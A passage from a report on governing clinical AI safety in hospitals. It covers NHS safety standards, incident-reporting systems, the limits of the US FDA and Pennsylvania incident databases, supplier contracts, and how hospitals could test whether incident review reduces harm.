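In England, two NHS standards require makers of health software (DCB0129) and the organisations that use it (DCB0160) both to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. The maker and the hospital each keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients and what they have done about each one. A hazard log should include, for example, the risk that blood results stop arriving, and name the person who checks the feed. Before launch, the hospital's officer has to approve a written case that the remaining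 risks are acceptable.

This arrangement gives a hospital someone to call at the company when a tool fails. It resembles Duke's system of owners, but it applies across the NHS and to all health software covered by the standards, whether or not it uses AI. However, a safety officer who covers dozens of systems may have little time for any one of them, and a hospital can let the same person help introduce a tool and approve its safety. Duke separates those two roles, which is better.

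The NHS uses the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. Hospitals choose which incidents to investigate in depth by how much they could learn from them, and they study the whole system of work instead of looking for one person's mistake. A hospital could investigate the broken feed thoroughly even if nobody had been hurt. It could also decide that a single low score was not worth investigating and never find the fault.

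NHS England's *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)* defines an incident to include something unexpected or unintended that "failed to happen" and could have led to harm, which covers a missing alert. Someone must still notice the missing alert and record it. According to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)*, recording is largely voluntary, apart from some deaths and cases of severe harm. The national system received 829,300 records between January and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)*, so even a well-described software fault could be hard to find among them.

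Aidan Fowler, NHS England's national director of patient safety, wrote in its *Digital clinical safety strategy* that several recent incidents involving algorithms could have affected the care of thousands of patients.

### What the incident databases contain

Pennsylvania has the largest database of patient safety events in the United States, and its hospitals must report events even when nobody was harmed. *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) analysed 326,672 reports from a single year. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) searched the database for mentions of AI and found very few reports that described AI as a cause.

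In most of the sampled reports, AI had helped to detect or prevent a problem, for instance by spotting something on a scan that a person had missed. In some reports, software correctly predicted that a patient was about to get out of bed, but staff arrived after the patient had fallen. In a few cases, AI contributed to the problem. One new program produced so many notifications from a monitoring device that staff reportedly took longer to find an urgent one.

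These results can't show that AI rarely causes harm, because Taylor could find only the reports that mentioned AI. The Patient Safety Authority now asks hospitals to write "AI" and the product's name in their reports. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has had a similar problem with chatbots that its clinicians use to draft notes and summarise care. Its inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found no AI-specific way to report incidents and no label on notes that AI had written. The department has since begun adding AI events to its reporting system.

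It is also unclear what staff should report. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, Jones, who oversees the Pennsylvania data, asks whether a clinician rejecting unsuitable advice from AI counts as an event. If every wrong alert counted, the first Epic Sepsis Model would have led to at least 6,128 reports at one Michigan hospital in under a year. Hospitals can count ordinary false alerts automatically and keep incident reports for failures that would not show up in the totals.

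The FDA's database of problems with medical devices now has more reports about AI, but they provide little more information. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports linked to AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar, accounted for 594 of them (63%). The paper states that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but its table contradicts this, since even the four largest product categories account for only 82%.

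All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. Both events classified as deaths involved people who used the blood sugar monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. The study ends before the FDA cleared any of the four sepsis and deterioration products discussed in the last section, so it provides no evidence about their safety.

Researchers can't easily search device databases for AI either. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that these databases have no AI-specific codes, so its researchers had to screen entries by hand. The coding system used in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* puts ordinary software faults and AI faults in the same category.

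The number of times people used each device is also missing. Ten reports about a tool used 1,000 times would be alarming, while 20 about a tool used a million times might not be. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of AI devices, a lower rate than for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer, people may use them less, or staff may fail to recognise when a device is at fault. Babic and colleagues point out that a company with many reports may simply be more diligent about filing them.

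A hospital can solve this problem for its own tools because it knows how many patients each one scores. Duke's dashboards normalise counts to allow for differences in scale. If one tool has four incidents among 20,000 patients and another has two among 1,000, the second tool's incident rate is ten times the first's.

### Secrecy, suppliers and small hospitals

Hospitals report more candidly if a patient's lawyer can't use the report against them. A 2005 US law therefore keeps the analyses that hospitals prepare for Patient Safety Organizations confidential and out of most lawsuits. The patient's lawyers can still obtain her medical record, and probably the score history too, because the hospital created it while caring for her.

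Confidentiality helps an organisation collect reports but makes them harder to learn from. A warning that "a deterioration tool failed at a hospital" is useless to other hospitals, which need to know the product, the version and the type of fault. A Patient Safety Organization could publish those details without revealing where the incident happened if hundreds of hospitals use the product, but if one hospital built the model, the details would identify that hospital. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider stronger legal protection for hospitals that share such information. That would probably produce more reports, but any new protection should preserve the patient's right to an explanation.

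The supplier may hold the records that a review needs most, such as what changed in the latest version. If the pneumonia patient's hospital can't rerun the old version, it can't tell whether the data or the model was at fault. Its contract with the supplier should therefore guarantee access to inputs, scores and version history, and require notice of updates. Ratwani adds that contracts typically protect suppliers of electronic records from liability, and he sees the same happening with AI. A supplier that isn't liable for an incident has less reason to investigate it. Users can also withhold help from a supplier. The maker of the blood sugar monitor told the FDA that one user had refused to help it investigate.

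In England, a 2022 law partly addresses both problems. It lets the national safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, require hospitals and companies to hand over information, and it restricts what the investigator may disclose. But the investigator can take on only a small number of subjects a year, so hospitals still review most incidents themselves.

Few small hospitals could copy Duke. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a slide deck for community health centres, says these centres struggle with limited computing systems, overstretched compliance staff and little power to negotiate with suppliers. The slides also claim, without citing a source for either figure, that 72% of health systems use or are testing AI while fewer than 30% have a formal system for governing it.

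A small hospital could still do the most useful parts. It could list its tools, name a clinician for each, have the supplier monitor the data feeds, keep NEWS2 charts ready, and share an AI reviewer with neighbouring hospitals. Separating the deployment and governance teams is harder when only one person understands the software, but a reviewer from another hospital would help.

### Does this kind of review reduce harm?

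No study among these sources shows that reviewing incidents involving AI reduces harm. Duke's white paper describes a procedure, the Joint Commission certifies that hospitals have such procedures, and neither has published a comparison of harm with and without them. Incident reporting in general is not a reassuring precedent. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* cites a 2018 study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals, which found preventable injuries in 7% of stays after decades of work on patient safety. That figure doesn't show whether there would have been more injuries without incident reporting.

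The number of reports can't show whether patients are safer. Jones says that a rise usually means staff are recognising and reporting more events, so a hospital that introduces an AI flag should expect more reports even if safety improves. Deaths caused by faulty software are probably too rare at any one hospital to show an improvement either.

Reports can still reveal dangers that people would otherwise miss. About 96% of Pennsylvania's reports concern events without serious harm. By comparing these with the rest, researchers found that falls around the time of discharge were more than two and a half times as likely as other falls to cause serious injury. A national collection of AI incident reports might reveal similar patterns, such as a product that fails after every laboratory update.

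Hospitals could test their own procedures without waiting for patients to be harmed. A safety team could create a fictional patient in a test copy of the system, stop the patient's blood results from reaching the software, and measure how long it takes anyone to notice. If a group of hospitals introduced automatic checks of the data feed at different times, in random order, researchers could compare detection times with and without the checks. Finding a fault in 20 minutes instead of 11 hours would be better evidence than a certificate, though it wouldn't prove that the checks had saved anyone's life.
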